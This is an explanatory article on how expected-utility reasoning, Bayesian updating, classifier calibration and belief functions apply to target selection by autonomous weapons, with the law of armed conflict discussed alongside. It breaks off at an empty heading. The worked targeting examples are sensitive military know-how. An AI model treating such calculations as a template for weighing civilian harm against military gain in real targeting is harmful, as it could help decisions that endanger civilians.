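# Expected-utility decision-making in autonomous weapons

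## What it means for a weapon to maximise expected utility

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors often leave some doubt about what an object is, and nobody can predict exactly what an attack will do, so the outcomes of firing and holding fire are both uncertain. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have a standard method for such choices. They give every possible outcome a probability and a value, called its utility, and recommend the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Engineers can readily apply this method to weapons, but whether they should depends on where the probabilities come from, who supplies the values, and how the resulting decisions fit the law of armed conflict.

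### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the one in US military policy, which covers any weapon that can, after activation, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch also use it. It is broad enough to include missile-interception systems, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on enemy radars) and even landmines. Some governments have preferred narrower definitions. The British defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

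States still dispute the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. On 4 September 2026 a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted a report that describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft wording workable and urged governments not to narrow it. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari is less satisfied with the wording because it depends on capability, so a sensor that merely could feed data into an attack might count as part of the weapon. In November 2026 governments agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots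 agree to more talks* (2026).

Humans nearly always tell a weapon what kind of thing to attack. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of those talks, the group's chair explained that a system is still autonomous if people name a class of targets and the system picks the objects within that class. The case is different if the people planning the attack have themselves identified a particular formation.

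The American definition and the UN wording both concern who picks the target, not how the machine picks it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the American categories rest mainly on the operator's role rather than on technical sophistication. A landmine and a drone that weighs probabilities against values can therefore fall into the same category, although only the drone does anything like making a decision in the decision theorist's sense.

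### The calculation

Decision theorists work with an idealised "rational agent". An agent is anything that picks one action from several, such as a person, a committee or a program. It holds its beliefs as probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the possibilities. In a machine, these beliefs are stored numbers. The agent ranks outcomes by utility, a number measuring how good or bad an outcome is by the standards built into the decision. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

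For an action *a*, a set of possible states of the world *s*, and evidence *e*, the formula is:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *e*) × U(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*

Here P(*s* | *e*) is the agent's probability for state *s* given the evidence *e*, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of taking action *a* when *s* is the true state. When the action affects what happens, as when a missile may miss, the probability of each outcome must also depend on the action.

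Suppose a weapon has detected a vehicle that is either a lawful target or a civilian object. The weapon can attack or hold fire. The sensor evidence supports a probability of 0.9 that the vehicle is a lawful target. The utilities below are invented.

| | Lawful target (0.9) | Civilian object (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | +10 | −100 |
| Hold fire | −5 | 0 |

Holding fire against a lawful target scores −5 because the vehicle may go on to attack someone. The two sums are:

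EU(attack) = (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −100) = 9 − 10 = −1

EU(hold fire) = (0.9 × −5) + (0.1 × 0) = −4.5

The rule selects attacking, despite its negative expected utility, because holding fire has a lower one. A reader who objects to attacking with a one-in-ten chance of destroying a civilian vehicle may simply disagree with the table's utilities. If the utility of destroying a civilian vehicle were −200 instead of −100, the expected utility of attacking would fall to −11 and the weapon should hold fire. This single change in value judgement reverses the action even though the sensors and evidence are the same.

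The −1 has no meaning by itself, because attacking would still score higher if 50 were added to every number in the table or if every number were doubled. The choice depends on how the differences between the numbers compare. In the original table, a mistaken attack is 100 units worse than holding fire, and a missed opportunity is 15 units worse than attacking.

Utility also differs from a count of physical things, such as vehicles destroyed or people killed. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 1988) illustrates this with a puzzle-solving program that can either take a guaranteed 55-move solution or toss a coin for a solution of 10 or 90 moves. The coin toss averages 50 moves, so a user who cares only about the average should gamble. But a cautious user might assign a utility of 1 to the 10-move solution, 0.6 to the 55-move solution and 0 to the 90-move one. The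 gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5, so this user should take the guaranteed solution. A user desperate for a short solution might assign the 55-move one a utility of only 0.1, and should gamble. Similarly, two commanders who agree on the average number of casualties from a strike can rank it differently if it carries a small chance of catastrophe.

Hansson and Mayer also give a military example, in which a general compares battle plans by the danger to equipment, the danger to civilians and the proximity of journalists. Another general who chose different attributes, or weighted the same ones differently, might arrive at a different best plan, and the arithmetic provides no way to decide which general is right.

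### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows

It is fair to ask why a rational agent should multiply and add at all, when it could, say, always avoid the worst case. The usual answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947). They considered an agent choosing between lotteries, meaning packages of outcomes with known probabilities. In the usual modern statement, the agent's preferences must meet four axioms:

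- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it keeps that preference when both come mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

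Independence is the least obvious of these axioms. Suppose a commander would rather strike a bridge than a depot. Independence requires the commander to keep that preference when bad weather has a 30% chance of stopping either strike, because the weather affects both options equally.

An agent whose preferences meet all four axioms ranks lotteries as if it had assigned a utility to each outcome and compared the expected utilities. Its preferences determine the utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is why adding 50 to the whole table changed nothing.

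The theorem concerns the consistency of preferences, and none of its axioms mentions civilians, soldiers or harm. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences would satisfy all four axioms even if it preferred destroying school buses to destroying tanks. The theorem therefore does not determine which preferences an agent should have, and the utilities represent moral values only if the preferences behind them already did.

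In the theorem, the preferences come first and the numbers describe them. A weapon's designers would have to work in the opposite direction, writing down numbers that then determine the machine's "preferences". The machine will then be coherent even if nobody endorses its choices. Hansson and Mayer accept that a decision-maker may be unable to state utilities on demand, and suggest that analysts observe choices among sample outcomes and fill in the rest. That seems workable for delivery routes. For civilian deaths, most of the sample choices would presumably be hypothetical, and people's answers may be too inconsistent to fit any utility function.

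The theorem has two further limits that matter for weapons. It takes the probabilities as given, but on a battlefield they are unknown. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, but a coherent set of probabilities can still be badly wrong about the world. The theorem also assumes continuity. Suppose an agent prefers destroying a tank to doing nothing, and doing nothing to killing a child. Continuity requires the agent to accept a gamble that would otherwise destroy the tank but carries some small, nonzero chance of killing the child, rather than do nothing. A person who would refuse every such gamble has preferences that no ordinary utility function can represent. The theorem gives that person no reason to change those preferences unless he or she already accepts continuity as a requirement of rationality.

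### The calculation inside the weapon

Saying that a weapon maximises expected utility can mean three things. A program could calculate expected utility during the mission. Planners could calculate it beforehand to decide how to set the weapon up, for example by choosing a simple firing rule and installing only that rule. Investigators could calculate it after an attack to judge whether the decision was a good one, even if the weapon was a landmine, which calculates nothing. An objection to machines weighing lives during a mission may therefore not apply to the other two uses.

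To calculate expected utility itself, a weapon would need software that stores utilities, estimates probabilities from its sensors and compares the expected utilities of its options before each attack. Present weapons work more simply, according to published accounts. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that autonomous weapons use sensors and software to match targets to pre-programmed profiles and technical indicators. They do not need AI to do this. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull gives the example of a weapon built to hunt tanks, which searches for heat, electromagnetic, acoustic or visual signatures that fit the profile of a tank and attacks when it finds a match.

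Fielded systems fit this picture with varying sophistication. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming projectiles, identifies objects by radar and then uses features such as direction and speed to determine whether an object is a viable target, according to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026). The V2U is a newer Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives into what it finds). According to Just Security, it was deployed in February 2025 and can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved.

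Other highly autonomous weapons leave the decision to attack to a person. Altius drones, made by the American firm Anduril, can recognise and track targets on their own, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. A weapon can also fly itself without choosing anything. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes the US military's LUCAS drone, used against Iran in February 2026, as navigating autonomously towards a target and detonating on impact. ABC News reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

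None of these accounts describes a weapon that stores utilities and multiplies them by probabilities. This is only weak evidence that no such weapon exists, because little about targeting software is public. The documented method is to match sensor signatures to a stored profile, and it is unknown how far any fielded weapon also uses explicit utilities.

Signature matching still requires a value judgement. Few matches are perfect, so somebody has to decide how close a match must be before the weapon attacks. With a looser setting, the weapon misses fewer tanks but produces more false positives, cases in which it classifies a protected person or object, such as a school bus, as a lawful target. Whoever chooses the setting builds a trade-off between these errors into the software, even if nobody writes down a utility for either.

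### The calculation as a planner's tool

Planners can make that trade openly, even for a weapon with crude software. Blanchard and Bruun divide military targeting into four phases: setting objectives, developing targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, but the decision to use force can originate in any of the first three. Much of the weighing of outcomes can therefore happen before launch. Some of it may involve AI-enabled decision support systems, which give people information, forecasts or recommendations but do not carry out attacks.

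In a Lieber Institute article, Trumbull imagines a drone that loiters over an area, looks for enemy armoured vehicles and dives into them. In tests it identifies armoured vehicles with 99 percent accuracy, but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull suggests that the commander deploy it at night, keep it at least 500 feet from schools, and fit a smaller munition where civilians may be near a genuine target.

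Trumbull argues from the law rather than decision theory, but each measure corresponds to a term in the expected-utility formula. Flying at night leaves the error rate at one in ten but makes an error less harmful, because the bus is probably empty. Keeping away from schools, where buses usually park overnight, lowers the chance that the drone encounters a bus. A smaller munition reduces the harm around a correctly identified vehicle. The calculation also includes how these measures affect the drone's mission. A drone that flies only at night and avoids parts of the area will find fewer armoured vehicles, and a smaller munition may fail to destroy one. A planner who uses expected utility has to decide how much of that loss to accept for each reduction in risk.

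All this depends on the weapon having settings that a commander can change. Trumbull tells weapons developers that restrictions on time, place and munition are feasible only if the weapon is designed to accept them and operators are trained to use them. American policy similarly requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### The calculation as a standard for judging afterwards

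An investigator who uses expected utility to judge a past attack considers the probabilities that the evidence supported at the time, not the outcome. By the utilities in the table above, attacking at a probability of 0.9 was the right choice, even though about one such attack in ten destroys a civilian object if the probability is accurate. A shot on poor evidence was a bad decision even if it happened to hit a tank.

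Under the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, commanders' decisions are similarly not judged with hindsight. Trumbull explains that commanders must make reasonable, good-faith assessments from the information they have or should have, and are not strictly liable for every harm to civilians. But the law does not require them to maximise anything. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but distinction and proportionality also bind states as customary law.

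Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires, among other things, that attackers do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilian. The protocol has separate rules for cases of doubt. Trumbull reads these duties as falling on people, who cannot delegate them to a machine.

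Proportionality resembles a comparison of expected harms and gains. Distinction instead prohibits an attacker from aiming at an object known to be civilian, however much utility the table assigns to the military gain.

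## From sensor readings to the probability that a target is lawful

The worked example above started from a probability of 0.9 that a vehicle was a lawful target. Sensors give only readings, such as heat or a radar echo, from which that probability must be calculated. Testers can count how often a given reading occurs with tanks and how often with buses, and Bayes' theorem converts those counts into the probability that an object with that reading is a tank. People often forget that the conversion also requires an estimate of how common tanks and buses are in the area.

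### Bayes' theorem and base rates

The imaginary drone in Trumbull's Lieber Institute article flags 99% of the armoured vehicles it detects, but also 10% of the school buses. These figures give the chance that an object of a known type will be flagged. A commander needs to know the chance that a flagged object is an armoured vehicle.

Let A mean that an object is an armoured vehicle, B that it is a school bus, and F that the drone flags it. There are two ways to work out the probability that an object is both armoured and flagged:

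P(A and F) = P(A) × P(F | A)

P(A and F) = P(F) × P(A | F)

The vertical bar means "given". Since both lines describe the same thing, their right-hand sides are equal, and dividing by P(F) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) / P(F)

P(A) is the base rate, the share of armoured vehicles among all the objects the drone will meet. P(A | F) is the posterior probability, the probability that an object is an armoured vehicle once it has been flagged. If the drone meets only armoured vehicles and buses, P(F) is P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | B) × P(B), the probability of a correct flag plus the probability of a mistaken one.

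Trumbull gives no base rates, so the numbers of vehicles below are invented.

| Armoured vehicles | School buses | Armoured vehicles flagged | Buses flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 49.5 | 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 200 | 4.95 | 20 | 20% |

The drone is the same in both rows. In the second area, four out of five vehicles it flags are school buses, because buses far outnumber armoured vehicles there. A commander would be badly mistaken to read "99 percent accuracy" as meaning that 99 percent of the things it attacks in that area will be armoured vehicles.

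A second form of the theorem is easier to calculate mentally. The drone is 9.9 times as likely to flag an armoured vehicle as a bus (0.99 divided by 0.10). This number is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying it by the odds before the evidence gives the odds after it. The odds go from 5 to 1 to 49.5 to 1 in the first area, and from 1 to 40 to about 1 to 4 in the second. For nine flags in ten to be correct, armoured vehicles would have to make up about 48% of the two kinds of object.

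Real areas contain more than two kinds of object. If the first area also contained 500 lorries and the drone mistook 1% of them for armoured vehicles, there would be five more false positives, and the share of correct flags would drop from 98% to 89%. So test results for only tanks and school buses are not enough to calculate the posterior probability in a place full of lorries, tractors and ambulances.

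A planner usually won't know the base rate exactly either. If the planner knows only from intelligence that armoured vehicles make up between 5% and 50% of the traffic (again assuming the rest is buses), the probability that a flagged object is armoured lies between 34% and 91%. Better tests of the drone would not reduce the planner's uncertainty about the traffic.

### How limits on time and place change the base rate

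The effect of Trumbull's proposed limits can be calculated for the area with 5 armoured vehicles and 200 buses, if the drone must stay 500 feet away from schools. During the day most buses are on the roads, so this zone might exclude only 20 of them. The drone then meets 180 buses, and about 22% of its flags are correct, hardly better than before. At night, 190 of the buses might be parked at schools, which leaves only 10 for the drone to meet and raises the share of correct flags to 83%.

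Flying at night therefore makes a mistake both less harmful and less likely, because the buses are then parked where the exclusion zone rules them out as targets. The zone would do little in a town where drivers take their buses home, and an enemy who learned of it could hide armoured vehicles beside schools.

Classifying an object as an armoured vehicle does not establish that it is a lawful target. Trumbull notes that tanks are military objectives by their nature, but that whether a bridge or a mobile-phone tower is one depends on its location, purpose or use. A camera may identify a bridge with near certainty without showing whether the enemy still uses it. Even an armoured vehicle may be a protected ambulance. If a flagged object is armoured with probability 0.98, and 95% of armoured vehicles in the area are lawful targets, the probability that this one is a lawful target is about 0.93,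 assuming that the drone flags lawful and protected armoured vehicles at the same rate.

### Why a classifier's score is not yet a probability

Trumbull's drone gives a yes or a no. Most modern image classifiers instead give each possible type of object a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. Engineers often call these scores "confidence". They look like posterior probabilities, but a classification with a score of 0.9 won't necessarily be right nine times in ten, because a neural network, the usual kind of classifier today, learns to produce scores that separate the examples in its training data.

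A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often its predictions are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in new settings, gives the example of a detector whose predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. To check calibration, testers sort predictions into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that proved correct. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the two usual ways to present the result. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against score, so a perfectly calibrated classifier falls on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between accuracy and score, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

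For instance, suppose a classifier gives 100 objects a score of 0.9 and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 a score of 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 10 points. A weapon would presumably attack only the objects with high scores, which are 20 points too high, so the average understates the error in the scores it acts on.

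A program can also be well calibrated without being able to tell targets from other objects. If half the objects in a test are tanks, a program that gives every object a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding the tanks.

Engineers can often improve calibration after training. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into scores, usually to make the scores less extreme. Isotonic regression fits a rising, step-shaped curve from the original scores to the observed frequencies. Lee and Kim compared such methods on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, training on images from one viewing angle and testing on others. Temperature scaling worked most consistently, while isotonic regression helped little or made calibration worse. With only a tenth of the images, a third method had a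 calibration error of 30%, and changing one of its statistical settings cut this to 6%. A calibrated probability therefore depends partly on engineers' choices that a commander will never see.

A score calibrated on a test set in which half the objects are armoured vehicles can be far off in an area with 5 armoured vehicles and 200 buses, because the base rate is different. A score of 0.9 on the balanced test set corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by the new base-rate odds of 1 to 40 gives a probability of about 18%. This correction works only if somebody knows both base rates and if armoured vehicles and buses look the same in the new area as they did in the test.

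### Calibration in unfamiliar conditions

Conditions in use will often differ from those in which a detector's scores were adjusted. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured how changing conditions affect calibration for two self-driving-car detectors, one using cameras and the other lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). They adjusted the scores on ordinary driving data, then tested the detectors on more ordinary data and on data with ten kinds of artificial corruption, each at three levels of severity. They also tested their own method, which adjusts each score according to how unfamiliar the object looks compared with the training data. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

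| | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with the unfamiliarity adjustment | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Adjusting the scores reduced the error in every column. But corrupting the data more than doubled the adjusted error for the camera and nearly quadrupled it for the lidar, and the new method reversed very little of that increase. The new method did better in a test with a real change of location. When the camera detector was trained and adjusted in Boston and tested in Singapore, its error was 10.1 points without adjustment, 5.1 with isotonic regression and 3.6 with the new method.

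Isotonic regression did well here but poorly in Lee and Kim's radar tests, so no method can be relied on to work everywhere. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying medical scans and animal photographs, and tested them under realistic changes such as a different scanner or region. Methods designed for changed conditions did not necessarily beat simpler ones. Adding some unrelated images to the adjustment data helped single models, and so did starting from a large pretrained model. But improving calibration under changed conditions often worsened it in familiar ones. A weapon's designer may therefore have to choose which conditions to calibrate for before knowing where the weapon will be used.

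Readjusting the scores with data from the new area could correct them, but it is hard to do. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* explains that the standard methods need examples with known answers, drawn from the same conditions in which the detector will work. An army at the start of a campaign may have plenty of images of the area but few reliable records of what each object was, because its soldiers may be unable to walk up to a vehicle and check, as testers can in peacetime.

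Even perfect recalibration would not restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews tests in artificial fog and concludes that recalibration can correct a detector's confidence scores while its accuracy still falls. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that the share of drone detections that were false rose steadily as the fog thickened. Training with foggy images lowered that share in all but the lightest fog but did not stop it rising.

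Radar works through fog, but a network that identifies vehicles in radar images may rely partly on the background. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this with synthetic aperture radar images, which are detailed pictures of the ground made from the air. On the MSTAR dataset, a network scored 99% with the whole image and 73% with the vehicle blanked out, when guessing would give 10%. The network had evidently learned to recognise the ground around each type of vehicle. On a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, accuracy was 96.8% in the scenes used for training and 22.8% in new ones. Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%.

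In another experiment, Shaya trained the network with steep-angle images of thirty vehicle types but not of the other ten, which appeared in training only from an angle 45 degrees away. When tested on steep-angle images of those ten types, the network identified just 9% correctly and assigned 89.5% to one of the other thirty types. Shaya calls such errors confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted labels and did not measure the scores. If a weapon's training images do not cover a civilian vehicle properly, the classifier may label it as one of the types they do cover, because it has no option for "none of these".

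Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes the best-known military case, an experimental American program for recognising missiles. It performed well under ideal conditions but failed when the sensor and viewing angle changed. According to Military Times, the program was right about 25% of the time in the 2021 test, while its reported confidence was 90%. Daniel Simpson, the air force general who disclosed the result, called it "confidently wrong". This is one anecdote about an old prototype, and the public accounts give too little detail to judge how typical it was. But it shows how much the decision can depend on the probability used in the formula. With the utilities in the earlier table, attacking is the better choice at a probability of 0.9, but at 0.25 its expected utility is −72.5, compared with −1.25 for holding fire.

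### How a Bayesian network combines evidence

An object's image is often only part of the evidence. A warship operator who sees an unknown aircraft on radar also has its speed and height, its response to identification signals, its position relative to civil air lanes, and perhaps an intelligence warning. Bladon and colleagues (2006) built a Bayesian network that combined these kinds of evidence for combat identification, the task of establishing what a detected object is and whose side it is on. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes misidentified an Iranian airliner and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

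A Bayesian network is a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The network below uses the same kinds of evidence as Bladon and colleagues did, but its structure is simpler and all its numbers are invented.

The first step is to choose the variables, called nodes, and list the states each can take. Here the identity node has two states, hostile aircraft and civil airliner. The other nodes, which also have two states each, are the intelligence warning, speed, altitude, the reply to an identification signal, and position relative to an air lane.

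Next, the designer draws an arrow from each node to every node that directly depends on it. An intelligence warning makes a hostile aircraft more likely, so an arrow runs from the warning to identity. Identity affects how an aircraft flies and whether it replies, so an arrow runs from identity to each of the four observations. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Without one between speed and altitude, the network treats them as unrelated once the identity is fixed.

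Every node then gets a table of conditional probabilities. For identity, let the probability that the aircraft is hostile be 10% if there is a warning and 1% if there is none. The tables for the observations follow.

| Observation | Probability if hostile | Probability if civil | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Low | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| No valid reply | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
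| Outside the air lane | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

The arrows reduce the number of probabilities a designer must supply from 63 to 11. Six two-state variables have 64 possible combinations, and without a network the designer would have to supply a probability for all but one of them, since the last follows from the rest.

Updating means applying Bayes' theorem to each observation in turn. With a warning in force, the probability that the aircraft is hostile starts at 10%. It rises to 18% on learning that the aircraft is fast, 47% that it is flying low, 89% that it has failed to reply, and 97% that it is outside the air lane. The order of the observations does not affect the final probability. Without the warning, the same four observations would raise the probability only to 74%, because the base rate would be 1% instead of 10%.

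Missing evidence needs no special treatment. If the altitude reading fails, the program adds the probabilities of "low" and "not low" under each identity. Each sum is 1, so altitude doesn't affect the result, and the other evidence gives 89%. If nobody knows whether a warning is in force, the network averages over the two possibilities. If warnings are in force 30% of the time, the starting probability is 3.7%, and the four observations raise it to 92%.

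A designer has to distinguish missing evidence from evidence of absence. An aircraft's silence is evidence only if the aircraft received an identification signal. A program that records "no reply" whether or not a signal was sent will treat some airliners as suspicious because the operator was too busy to signal them.

Adding arrows can make the network more realistic. Airliners fly low when they land, so the designer might add a node for a nearby airport and draw an arrow from it to altitude. If 80% of civil aircraft near an airport are low, against 40% of hostile ones, low altitude there has a likelihood ratio of one half instead of four and becomes mild evidence that the aircraft is civil. With the warning and the other three observations unchanged, the probability that the aircraft is hostile falls from 97% to 80%.

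All these results depend on the accuracy of the tables. The designer can estimate the usual speeds of airliners from millions of flights, but hostile aircraft approaching a particular ship are rare, and their crews may fly differently from last time or imitate an airliner. For such entries the designer has to rely on expert judgement. In a network, these guesses are explicit numbers, which they need not be in rule-based software, so an expert who thinks one is wrong can at least identify it.

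### Counting the same evidence twice

Leaving out an arrow can make a network overconfident. Two cameras on a weapon each run a program that labels 90% of armoured vehicles "armoured" and wrongly gives the same label to 10% of buses. If the two kinds of vehicle are equally common, one "armoured" label raises the probability that the vehicle is armoured from 50% to 90%. If the two programs also err independently, two such labels have a combined likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 = 81, and the probability rises to 98.8%.

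Now suppose both cameras run the same program from nearly the same angle, so that the second label always repeats the first. The second label then adds no information, and the correct probability is still 90%. A network that treats the labels as independent will still give 98.8%, which implies a chance of error of about one in 80 when the true chance is one in ten. With five such cameras, the implied chance of error falls to about one in 59,000, although the true chance is still one in ten.

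Real sensors usually fall in between. If the second program copies the first program's label half the time and otherwise judges independently, two "armoured" labels justify a probability of 94%. This is a much smaller increase from 90% than two fully independent programs would give.

Dependence can be hard to spot, because sensors that look different may share a weakness. The two radar-reading networks that Shaya tested both relied heavily on the background, even though one had learned first from photographs and the other from about 180,000 radar images. Two such networks could easily both mistake a bus for a tank because it stands in the kind of field where tanks stood in their training images, so their agreement would be weak evidence about the vehicle.

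The standard remedy is to give the dependent observations a common parent in the network, such as fog or type of terrain. The second label then counts for less. But the designer has to think of the shared cause first and then test the sensors together to measure how strongly it affects them jointly.

A program can also count the base rate twice. Lee and Kim point out that a classifier's scores can feed into other probabilistic models, and a Bayesian network is a natural choice. But a score already reflects the mix of objects in the classifier's training data. To use the score as evidence, the designer has to divide out that base rate before the network applies the new one.

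### The 2006 experiment and what followed

Bladon and colleagues also ran an experiment with 14 experienced subjects. Choosing experienced subjects was sensible, since a novice might welcome advice that an experienced operator would find obvious or distracting. But the small number of subjects is a serious limit. In the simplest kind of comparison, where each person works once with an aid and once without, at least 12 of the 14 would have to do better with the aid for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An experiment of that size could miss a modest benefit, and it could not establish how often a rare and disastrous error occurs.

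An experiment with human subjects also measures something different from an autonomous weapon's performance, because an operator can notice an odd reading, ask for another, or ignore the machine. A weapon that attacks on the network's output alone has no such check. The 2006 work is therefore best read as an early attempt to help people identify aircraft, and it provides little evidence about how safely a machine could do so alone.

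Researchers later applied the same technique to related problems. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, reviewed the factors used in earlier work to judge how threatening an aircraft is, and built an air defence network that could handle imperfect observations. They tested it on a synthetic scenario. Such a test can confirm that a network behaves as its designers intended, but it usually can't check their assumptions about enemy aircraft, because the scenario is built on the same assumptions.

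Later defence work also addressed how to attach evidence to the right object. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes an enemy and a civilian craft whose radar tracks cross. After the crossing, nobody can tell which is which, and an earlier identification may now be attached to the wrong track. Farrell's method spreads the uncertainty over both tracks until new evidence arrives. If one then proves to be civilian, the other must be the enemy. This deduction is only as reliable as the identifications made before the tracks crossed. A simple network like the one above does not account for swapped tracks, because it assumes that every reading belongs to the same aircraft.

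### Belief functions as a rival

Farrell's method is based on belief functions rather than ordinary Bayesian probabilities. Belief-function methods grew out of work by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Defence engineers have compared the two approaches for decades. *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* (Peri, 2001), for example, compares them for aircraft identification.

The dispute is about how to represent ignorance. In the Bayesian approach, an analyst who knows nothing about whether a vehicle is a bus or an armoured vehicle usually gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. An analyst who has watched 1,000 vehicles pass and found that half were buses also gives 0.5, so the probability alone does not show how much evidence supports it.

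Belief functions allow an analyst to assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. For example, given a sensor report, the analyst might assign a weight of 0.6 to "armoured", 0.1 to "bus" and 0.3 to "one or the other". The belief that the vehicle is armoured is 0.6, the weight that directly supports it. Its plausibility is 0.9, the total weight that does not contradict it. The difference of 0.3 is the weight that the evidence leaves undecided. If the analyst has no evidence, all the weight goes to "one or the other", so the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 1.

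Farrell also wants to allow for possibilities that nobody has listed, and illustrates this with a puzzle associated with the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor thinks a patient's headaches are 99% likely to be migraine and 1% likely to be a stroke. Another thinks allergies are 99% likely and a stroke 1%. A stroke is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Bayesian inference and the original Dempster–Shafer rule both assign it 100%. Farrell's version, the transferable belief model, instead assigns 99.99% of the weight to the answer being something neither doctor considered.

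The example is less damaging to Bayesian methods than it looks. The absurd result arises because each doctor gives the other's favourite diagnosis a probability of zero, which no evidence can change. If each doctor instead gave the other's favourite 1% and reduced their own to 98%, combining the two opinions would give a stroke a probability of about 0.5%, with the rest split evenly between migraine and allergies. A Bayesian can also add "something else" to the list of diagnoses. And when two experts contradict each other so flatly, one of them may just be wrong, in which case the correct diagnosis was already on the list.

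Still, Shaya's misidentified vehicles show that the practical worry is real, because a classifier that must choose from a fixed list will choose something. It is unclear whether belief functions would do better in battle. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), an Australian defence report, argues that a network of belief functions is more likely to give realistic results because it can model ignorance, but concedes that it is much more complex mathematically. The report supports its argument with example calculations and a prototype, but showing that the extra complexity reduces errors would require a comparison on real tracks with known answers.

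Belief functions also lose part of their advantage when the weapon has to act. Expected utility requires ordinary probabilities, so Farrell's method first splits any weight assigned to a set of possibilities equally among its members. In the example above, half of the 0.3 goes to "armoured", which makes its probability 0.75. If the analyst had listed tractors as a third possibility and put the 0.3 on "any of the three", the probability would be 0.70 with the same sensor readings. A designer who wants the weapon to take ignorance into account has to do so before the conversion, for instance by having it hold fire or ask a human whenever the gap between belief and plausibility is too wide.

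## Bayesian networks compared with deterministic software

Bayesian networks and belief functions both quantify uncertainty, while simple signature matching does not. Engineers often call matching software "deterministic", and partly because that term is ambiguous, people tend to assume that such software is more predictable than software that uses probabilities.

### Two meanings of "deterministic"

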